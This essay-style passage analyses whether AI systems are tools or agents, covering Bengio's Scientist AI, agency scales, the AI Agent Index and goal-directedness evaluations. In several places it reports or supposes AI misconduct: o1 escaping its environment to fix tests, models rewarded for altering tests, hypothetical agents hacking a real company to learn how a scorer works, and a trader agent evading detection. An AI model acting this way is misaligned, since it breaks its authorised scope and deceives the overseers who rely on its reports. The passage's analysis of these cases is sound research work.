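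People also often want the result more than the advice, as in Gwern's example of wanting to be at a destination rather than to have good directions. Critics of Karnofsky pointed out that most software already acts without asking. For example, a car corrects a skid without first showing its driver a suggestion.

This economic argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?* observes that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because customers want that, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues described generalist agents as the leading companies' focus.

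Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only report what it has calculated, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Agents can also learn more efficiently by choosing what to learn from. For example, a medical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. Similarly, some neural networks use a mechanism called attention to concentrate on the most relevant parts of their input.

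Gwern's argument shows that choice is useful inside a learning system, but not that the choices have to serve preferences about the world. A neural network can choose which part of a picture to process without ranking states of the outside world. A tool could recommend stopping a trial early and leave the decision to the doctors. Some researchers also reply that large models get most of their abilities from predicting fixed data, and comparatively little from learning from actions.

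*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that engineers can't keep a system docile just by wanting to, because training for effectiveness also makes systems behave more like agents. It cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's o1 escaped its environment to fix broken tests. The model had a task and some means of acting, so the incident is evidence about how persistently such a system pursues its task. It is weaker evidence about a system trained only to explain data.

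### The three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues propose a system of that last kind in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They think the dangers of losing control come from three properties together, each of which is a matter of degree:

- Intelligence is the ability to learn, use knowledge and reason.
- Affordances are the actions a system can take to change the world.
- Goal-directedness is a drive towards some outcomes over others, other things being equal.

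Removing any one of broad knowledge, goals or the ability to act should prevent most kinds of loss of control. A self-driving car has goals and can act, but if it knows only about driving, it is unlikely to work out how to outwit its owners. Someone who wants a system with broad knowledge has to restrict its goals or its ability to act.

Bengio and colleagues describe goal-directedness as breaking a symmetry. An image classifier that learns to give each category its correct probability does not favour any category, because the data determine its answers. If its designer counts mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs, the classifier has something like a preference, and the designer could just as easily have chosen the opposite. An agent also needs a lasting internal state to keep track of the outcome it is pursuing.

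Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that is meant to have general intelligence without goals. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, with no freedom to choose an answer for any other reason. Its affordances would also be minimal, because it could only report probabilities. The design restricts both goals and affordances so that the failure of one safeguard need not be a disaster.

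It is meant to help scientists, to block dangerous actions by other AI systems, and to help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent.

### How a Scientist AI would learn

The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories about the causes of what people have observed, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. A theory's weight depends on how simple it is and how well it predicts the data:

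*P*(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−*length*) × *P*(data | theory),

where *length* is the number of bits needed to state the theory. To answer a question *X*, the inference machine should average over all the theories:

*P*(*Y* | *X*, data) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *X*, theory) × *P*(theory | data).

Suppose two equally short theories fit everything known about a new drug. On one theory, the drug has a 20% chance of causing serious harm, and on the other it has no chance. The average is 10%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would stop the drug. An ordinary neural network might learn only the second theory and classify the drug as safe, because its training objective doesn't require it to learn both.

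Nobody could list every theory and add up the results, so neural networks would have to approximate both parts. Bengio and colleagues suggest generative flow networks, which learn to produce each candidate theory with a probability proportional to a score. They should produce all of the good theories, whereas a network that maximised the score could keep producing the same one. The inference machine could then train on as many artificial examples as the world model can generate. Go is a precedent, since a program can use rules that fit on a page to generate millions of games and learn to play far better than any person.

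The training is also supposed to separate what is true from what people say. A language model learns to predict the next words of a text, including texts written by liars. The Scientist AI would treat "somebody wrote that this drug is safe" as an observation whose possible causes include the drug's actual safety and the writer's financial interests.

It could even help plan research by suggesting experiments likely to distinguish between its theories. People would decide whether to carry them out.

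In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail. The full version would need to be trained from scratch so that it doesn't inherit people's goals by imitating them. When they published the proposal, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on theories in particular fields that were short enough for fairly small networks to generate. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the system. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. The donation is a sign of continued investment, but it doesn't show that the full system works.

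### Whether it would stay free of goals

A system with no goals can still affect the events it predicts. Suppose it forecasts a bank's chance of failing. If people hear 5%, they leave their money in the bank and the chance stays at 5%. If they hear 90%, they rush to withdraw their savings and the chance rises to 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once people heard it, so something about the system other than accuracy will determine which one it gives.

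Bengio and colleagues' main remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw the answer. In the example, the only correct forecast would then be 5%. A second copy of the system could judge whether publishing the forecast would do harm. But people often want to know what will happen after they have read the forecast and acted on it, which is a different question. The imagined situation must also be consistent with what the system knows. If that situation has a probability of zero, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits.

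A forecaster rewarded for its accuracy over many years would be more dangerous, because it would gain by making the world easier to predict. The Scientist AI avoids this incentive because it learns from a fixed set of data and its training never rewards an answer for its effects. This matters because a search for successful behaviour can produce a system that acts as if it had a goal, like the vacuum robot whose selected rules included closing the door. The Scientist AI would also start afresh with every question, so it could not carry a plan from one answer to the next.

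A remaining worry is that the world model might adopt a theory with a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a theory would take longer to state, and ten extra bits would divide its weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. They also argue that any computation used for scheming would make the theory's predictions worse. They acknowledge that this needs more research.

The same penalty can suppress a correct warning. If the theory that predicts harm from the drug takes ten more bits to state than its rival, and the data do not yet favour either, the harm theory's weight falls to 1/1,025. The estimated chance of harm is then about 0.02%, so the guardrail allows the drug. The number of bits depends on the language used to describe theories, and Bengio and colleagues consider the choice of language an open question.

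The approximations are another weak point. More computation should bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities, which is an advantage if more computation makes other systems more dangerous, but this is guaranteed only as computation grows without bound. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. A searcher who hasn't visited every spot may have missed one. If the system misses the one theory on which an action is catastrophic, its estimate of the risk will be too low, and it may not report much uncertainty either.

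If a user asks a Scientist AI which steps would achieve a goal, its answer may include the usual instrumental ones, such as acquiring resources, although the AI doesn't want anything itself. The user could then put it in a loop like the one above. Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy check each question and answer, and refuse if the probability of harm is too high. This could work while the developer runs the system, but someone who stole a copy could leave out the check. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough and also call for laws and treaties.

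I think the proposal makes a good case that general knowledge doesn't have to come with goals. It is less convincing as a way of preventing dangerous agents, because anyone who has the system can add the missing parts.

### Agency in separate parts

Some researchers generalise this point by dividing agency into four components: goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act. A person has all four, but they can also be split among different people or machines.

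| Arrangement | Goals | Awareness | Planning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client with a coach | Client | Client | Coach | Client |
| A patient following a doctor's prescription | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Patient |
| A firm that hires someone to build a website | Firm | Both | Both | Employee |
| A doctor treating a patient in a coma | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |

A planner in such an arrangement does not need to share the goal it plans for. A homeowner with no wish to steal anything can work out how a burglar would break into the house. In principle, a machine could similarly produce excellent plans for whatever goal its user supplied without having a goal of its own.

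This division gives safety researchers more options than a choice between agents and tools. They could test a planner on its own, keep its goals in a document that people can read and revise, and limit what the part that acts can do. It also means they need to examine whole products, not just their models, because a company might show that none of its models has lasting goals and still sell a product in which a model, a stored instruction and a connection to a bank account form an agent.

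Separating the components may be difficult in practice. Training a good general planner might give it goals that distort its plans, or its developers might insert such goals. Passing all the relevant information between components takes time, so an undivided system may work better and sell better. It is also unclear how much a tendency to seek power depends on combining the components in one system. A planner and a motor that are harmless separately can be harmful together, so testing each part does not replace testing the whole system.

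### Harms that need no preferences

A system without preferences will also not object to what its user wants. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could use a Scientist AI to design biological weapons or write propaganda for particular groups of voters. Making the system more accurate would make both easier. *llms as a planning overhang* adds that language models that can plan may be fairly harmless now but could make later agents much more capable by giving them good planners from the start.

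Correct answers can also do harm when many people follow them. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes *N*/100 minutes when *N* drivers use it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A navigation program then finds a lane that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time to drive. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is still faster than a wide one, so the program sends everyone along both narrow roads. The trip now takes 80 minutes, and any driver who goes back to an old route takes 85.

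This is called Braess's paradox. The program has made everyone 15 minutes late by giving each driver the fastest route available. The program has no preference for traffic jams, and no driver could discover the mistake by checking their directions. Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly blame navigation programs for this sort of problem.

People who rely on a system are less likely to catch its errors, even when they could. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, were deciding more and more games, so keeping a person in charge of the final decision had become a disadvantage.

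The chess players could see who won, but a doctor or an engineer may not find out for years that a recommendation was wrong. If a tool makes one serious error in every 1,000 answers, and checking an answer takes five minutes, its user must spend about 83 hours checking for each serious error. Many users would give up long before that and approve whatever the tool recommended.

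## Where language models and their agents belong

The same language model can answer questions on a website and book flights through another program, so neither "tool" nor "agent" describes it in every use. Its class depends on how developers trained it and what they connected it to.

### One model at four stages

| Stage | Percepts | What training rewards | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | A passage of existing text | A high probability for the word that really came next | A probability for each possible next word |
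| Following instructions | A request and the conversation so far | Replies that people rate highly | A reply |
| Reinforcement on long tasks | A task and the results of earlier steps | Success at the end | A long series of steps |
| Running in a loop with tools | Files, web pages and error messages | Usually nothing, because training has stopped | Commands that change files, accounts and machines |

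Developers first train the model to predict existing text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. If the model gives a probability *p* to the token that comes next, its penalty is −log *p*. After "The capital of France is", a model that gives "Paris" a 90% chance gets a penalty of about 0.11, and one that gives it a 10% chance gets about 2.3. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

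The text already exists, so the model's predictions can't change it into something easier to predict. AlexNet, an image classifier, was in the same position, and on Butlin's account such a system pursues no goal. Ranking words by how likely they are doesn't amount to preferring some outcomes over others. The model may give "The patient died" a higher probability than "The patient recovered" without preferring that the patient die. In the coarse classification it belongs with the compiler, because it only turns an input into an output.

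A short program produces a whole page by repeatedly picking a word using these probabilities, adding it to the passage and running the model again. The growing passage works like a reflex agent's record of the past. The model may still plan ahead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models selected later words before producing the words in between. But a model can plan a rhyme before writing the line without having a preference about the world.

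A model from the first stage may respond to a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists. Developers therefore train it on examples of helpful replies, and then often use reinforcement learning to favour replies that people rate highly. One common method also penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. If *P*₀(*y* | *x*) is the original probability of reply *y* to request *x*, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the rating, the best policy under this method gives each reply a probability proportional to

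*P*₀(*y* | *x*) × *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Suppose the original model answers a question 40% of the time and lists more questions 60% of the time. If raters score the answer two points higher and β is 1, the answer's share rises to 83%.

This policy favours some replies over others, but the model can follow it without predicting what the user will do next. The model has at most a preference about its own actions, and it may just be following learned rules. Training can still produce bad rules. If raters like flattery, training will make flattery more common, just as selecting the vacuum robot's rules by a bad measure produced a robot that dumped dirt.

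In the third stage, developers set tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program, and reward the model if the program passes its tests at the end. Suppose the model succeeds 30% of the time when it edits the program immediately and 70% of the time when it reads the relevant files first. Training will make reading more common, although developers don't reward reading itself. If the model can also succeed 95% of the time by altering the tests, and the grader doesn't detect this, training will reinforce that even more strongly.

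The model now chooses steps for their contribution to a later reward. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, so the model qualifies as a minimal agent on his account. It may still lack preferences in the narrow sense, because it could have learned "read before editing" as a rule. The best evidence that a model has such preferences is the reasoning that many of these models write out before they act. A model that writes that one change would break the second test, and then makes a different change, has predicted consequences and chosen between them, provided the written reasoning determines what it does.

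The last stage can leave the model unchanged. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs change things outside the conversation. Suppose a user asks one to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. The instruction supplies a goal, the stored text keeps that goal in the model's input, and the tools let the agent search and pay. If one airline's site is down, the agent can try another. The whole system is a goal-based agent, even if the model does not have this goal without the instruction.

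A language model run in a loop, like any other question-answerer run that way, can meet every condition in the argument about shutdown. Whether it would resist shutdown depends on how much else its training has taught it to weigh.

In practice, these stages overlap. Developers often train models on long tasks inside a loop with tools, and anyone can put a model from the second stage into such a loop.

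### Models as simulators

Some alignment researchers describe the model from the first stage as a simulator. On this account, training produces something like laws of physics for text, in that the model predicts how any given passage would probably continue. Some passages contain characters with goals, such as a courtier plotting to take the throne. The model produces the courtier's lines without wanting the throne, just as a weather program predicts rain without wanting it.

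*Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, a 2025 essay from a series comparing simulators and agents, rates the alignment risk of each kind of system. Agents have a high potential for misalignment because they push whatever their objective omits towards zero. Tools are safer, but the danger then comes from their users, who may be malicious or make mistakes. Useful tools also don't remove the incentive to build agents. Simulators have a mild to moderate risk, and blends of agents and simulators are hard to predict.

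The essay illustrates this with a system that trades stocks. If the system is mainly an agent, it will use inside information whenever that is profitable. Penalizing it for breaking the law may only teach it to evade detection. If it is mainly a simulator, it will behave as the trader it simulates would. A well-chosen trader will usually refuse to break the law, but might give in under enough pressure from the company, as some human traders do.

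Simulators get a low rating because of the order in which they learn. A conventional reinforcement learner starts with a fixed objective and builds a model of the world to achieve it. A simulator first learns a broad, approximate model of what people value, and any character's goals form within that model. The essay warns that further training could erode these broad values.

The high rating for agents rests on a claim stronger than the evidence for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that attributes omitted from an objective eventually suffer holds only under certain conditions, such as that the objective never changes. A commenter on the essay disputed the other half of the verdict, pointing out that people have goals of their own, so a simulated person is not automatically aligned with anyone. The commenter was told in reply that this was right, and that the essay had meant safety from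 unlimited pursuit of alien goals, which is only part of alignment.

A more basic objection is that a simulated agent is still an agent. A simulated chess player can beat a real opponent, and a simulated swindler connected to a real email account can cheat real people. Because people are agents, a model that imitates their writing well will produce behaviour that pursues goals, so presenting "simulator" and "agent" as alternatives is misleading.

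Defenders of the distinction accept that one system can be both, but they think it matters which part drives its behaviour. Suppose that in some chess position grandmasters play a brilliant move 20% of the time, a solid move 70% of the time and a blunder 10% of the time. A perfect imitator will play these moves at the same rates. A program that learned by reinforcement to win will play the brilliant move every time, if it finds it, and may find an even better one that no grandmaster would consider. According to the 2025 paper, reinforcement learning has made current language models behave more like the program that learned to win, one that uses the output of a simulator.

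I think the objection is right that whether a system imitates or optimises makes no difference to the harm it can do today, because a victim of fraud loses the same money either way. The distinction helps predict behaviour in new situations, where an imitator should stay roughly within the range of human behaviour but an optimiser may go outside it. It becomes less useful as developers add more reinforcement learning, because nobody can yet measure how much of a given model's behaviour comes from that and how much from imitation.

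### Four scales for comparing agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid a single line between agents and other systems. They place a system on four scales from 0 to 5. Three of the scales are lists of levels:

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | Can do no task |
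| 1 | Does one task alone, the rest under direct oversight | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | One goal that needs a complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs a person's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
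| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Also creates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

The fourth scale, efficacy, combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A system that only observes gets 0. Otherwise it gets 1, 2 or 3 points for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact. It gets no further points if its environment is a simulation, one more if it affects the real world only through people, and two more if it acts on physical things directly. A robot with constrained impact in a factory and an adviser with intermediate impact on what people do therefore both score 3.

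Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scales to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a chat program | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo, a self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo has mastered Go but can do nothing else, and people start and finish each match. ChatGPT-3.5 affects the world through the people who read its replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can control a browser and carry out longer sequences of actions. A self-driving car changes the physical world in ways that are hard to reverse and has to balance safety, speed and comfort, but it can only drive. These profiles can change quickly, because a developer who gives a chat model new tools raises its efficacy without altering the model.

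The profiles are useful for deciding how closely to supervise a system, which is what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed them for. They are less useful for finding out whether a system has preferences, because the goal complexity scale measures how complicated a goal the system can handle, wherever the goal comes from. AlphaGo clearly ranks outcomes, since it selects moves to maximise its chance of winning, yet its goal complexity is lower than that of ChatGPT-3.5, which may have no goal beyond the current request.

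The efficacy scale also fits software agents badly. A program that transfers money through a bank's computers does not act in a simulation, through a person or on a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat Claude as acting mainly through people while noting that it can also act more directly, but their efficacy score for it does not reflect this. *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), the version of the paper that *Nature* published in August, keeps the same four dimensions.

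*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) makes a rival proposal that is closer to the narrow sense of preference. It measures agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it persists with a goal. The paper suggests measuring and controlling these properties through the model's internal representations, which would let regulators cap agency in a particular field. On this scale, a chat model that drops a goal whenever its user changes the subject would presumably score low, even if the goal was complicated.

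### What the AI Agent Index counts

The AI Agent Index is a public database of agents on the market. Its criteria for including products changed between editions.

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) looked for a combination of four properties when choosing systems for the first edition of *The AI Agent Index*: achieving a goal without precise instructions on how to do it, affecting the world with little human mediation, acting as if pursuing an objective, and making long-term plans. They listed 67 systems, excluding language models on their own and products with no more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could already search the web.

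Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, made the criteria stricter and listed 30 systems. Each one must have all four of these properties:

| Criterion | What a system needs in practice |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | At least level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale |
| Goal complexity | It can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, given only a high-level task |
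| Interaction with its environment | It can write to a computer and choose its own tools |
| Generality | It can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks |

The product must also be important, available to the public and usable for general purposes. Of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled, only Claude with tools is the kind of system the index covers. ChatGPT-3.5 is not autonomous enough, and AlphaGo and Waymo are too specialised. The current index therefore leaves out a self-driving car that decides for itself when to brake, although it would count as an agent under nearly every definition in computer science.

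Neither edition requires a system to have preferences. The older one's test was whether a system acts *as if* it had an objective, and Staufer and colleagues replaced this with a test of how complex a task the system can complete. They say they use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes. Leaving preferences out is sensible for an index that relies on public documents, since no company's product page could show whether its model ranks outcomes.

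The index shows how much a product's class depends on its setting. Staufer and colleagues use a separate five-level scale for autonomy, from a user who directs every step (level 1) to one who only watches (level 5). Chat assistants usually work at levels 1 to 3, and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. Business agents are at levels 1 or 2 while an employee is designing them, but often at levels 3 to 5 once an incoming email or a database change can trigger them, since they can then act when nobody is at a screen to stop them.

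Safety testing of agents hasn't kept up with their autonomy. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents have frontier levels of autonomy, but developers have published agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of those. For most other products, the public has at best an evaluation of the underlying model, which may be a different kind of system from the agent that runs on it.

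### Whether models try to achieve the goals they are given

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If *R* is the model's average score on a task, *R*₀ is the score from acting at random, and *R*\* is the best score possible for something with the model's abilities, its goal-directedness is

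(*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀).

A value of 1 means that the model does its best, even if its best isn't very good.

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each one any number of times, with a typical error of about 10%. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose the model's measurements, when measuring is its only task, are accurate enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres. If its towers actually average 16.5, it has achieved 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

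Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in this way. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, or build the towers despite interruptions from random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages. Most models did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

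Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

These results describe models from early 2025. The experimenters left out models that reason at length because those models often invented the environment's responses. A low score could also mean that a model was pursuing another aim from its training, such as finishing quickly. The tests cover only goals given in the prompt, so even a perfect score would not show that a model has any goals when nobody has given it a task.

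### Whether models have preferences of their own

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences in language models that nobody had put in the prompt. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes described in words, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Larger models chose more consistently, and a single utility function fit their choices better than it fit those of smaller models.

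This result is notable because nobody trained the models to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but it is weaker evidence of preferences than it looks. A model forced to choose between two options will pick one even if it has a preferential gap between them, and its divided answers will look like indifference. Consistent answers also don't show that a ranking guides what the model does. A model that has learned what helpful assistants tend to say about poverty and war could give consistent answers for that reason alone, just as an actor can answer questions in character and behave differently at home.

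There are also general limits on what we can learn from an agent's choices. Arghal and colleagues cite Rajcic and Søgaard's argument that behavioural methods fail when goals are coarse or a situation leaves details open. A one-sentence description of an outcome leaves out nearly everything about how the outcome came about. Arghal and colleagues also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between a system's internal model and its real environment strictly limit what observers can infer about its goals.

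A better test would run the same model as an agent, with tools and a task that never mentions the ranking, and check whether the fitted ranking predicts what the model does. Accurate predictions would make the actor explanation much less plausible.

### Tests on newer models

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) reports on models that played timed games of Risk, a board game about conquering territory. The experimenters searched 946 of the models' written plans for references to the final objective. They found them in 58.5% of Gemini's plans, 3.1% of Claude's, 1.4% of Kimi's and 0.4% of GPT-5.1's. Gemini's share rose as it got closer to winning, from 39.8% when it held fewer than ten territories to 100% when it held at least 20.

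Turns with such a reference gained an average of 5.2 territories, compared with 4.1 for the others. This doesn't show that keeping the goal in view caused the difference, because most of the turns with a reference were presumably Gemini's, and anything else Gemini did well would raise their average too. An agent can also pursue a goal that it never writes down.

Arghal and colleagues went further by looking inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move one step at a time to a goal square in grids of different sizes, with the whole grid visible. About 97% of its steps were optimal in grids seven squares wide, and about 79% in grids fifteen squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on how particular layouts looked.

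The experimenters then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The experimenters suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This looks like the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, except that this model also has a goal in its prompt, which it usually follows instead of the habit.

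To find out what the model represented, they trained small networks to reconstruct the grid from its internal activity. The best of these identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, but it was vague about walls. More than half of the model's wrong moves (57.9% on average) would have been right in the reconstructed grid. This suggests that many of its failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But often two of the four moves lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance.

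The internal activity also contained information about the model's plans. After the model had reasoned about a grid, another small network could predict the model's next move from this activity 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Before the reasoning, the same kind of network could predict the first five moves about 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

To test whether the model uses the map to make its choices, Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They regard it as an open question whether the map has a causal effect on the choices. Their experiments make it likely that this model represents where its goal is and roughly how to get there, but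 they don't isolate a ranking of outcomes that someone could edit.

### When an agent exceeds its authorised scope

According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, OpenAI's o1 escaped its environment during an evaluation to fix broken tests. Such behaviour can be evidence that an agent pursues an objective, but it can also have other causes, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Suppose, for example, that a developer runs 1,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and allows them to attack only the machines set up for the test. The agents exchange messages, and 600 of them break into the computers of a real company that holds information about how the test's scorer works.

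The agents act far outside the authorised scope of their task in a way that could help them do well at it. One would expect this from a system that pursues an objective and treats the limits on its task as obstacles. Getting information about the scorer is a typical instrumental goal, since the information is useful whatever the test rewards.

There are at least three other explanations. Earlier training may have rewarded agents for examining how graders work, so they now do it by habit, whether or not it helps. The agents may be imitating hackers, a natural role in a test about hacking. Or they may have misjudged where the exercise ends and treated a real company's computers as part of it, which would be a mistake in their world model rather than their preferences.

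The number of agents that take part does little to decide between these, because the agents read one another's messages. Once a few have started, others may join because the messages make joining the obvious next step. Six hundred agents that influence each other are therefore much weaker evidence than 600 independent trials. The other 400 agents do not take part, which may mean that the behaviour depends on what each agent happens to read.

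Pursuing an objective would probably still best explain what the system as a whole does. Breaking into a company's computers usually takes many steps that depend on one another, and a system acting on fixed habits adapts badly when a step fails. Imitation is not really a competing explanation, because a system that convincingly imitates a hacker pursues a hacker's objectives. But the objective may come from the test and last only as long as the loop is running, so such a case would be poor evidence that the underlying model has lasting goals of its own.

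An experiment in a sealed copy of the test could help to separate the explanations. If the agents received a full description of the scorer at the start, they would not need to attack the other company to learn how the scorer works. Agents that were pursuing that information should then leave the company alone, while agents acting out of habit or playing a part would probably attack anyway.
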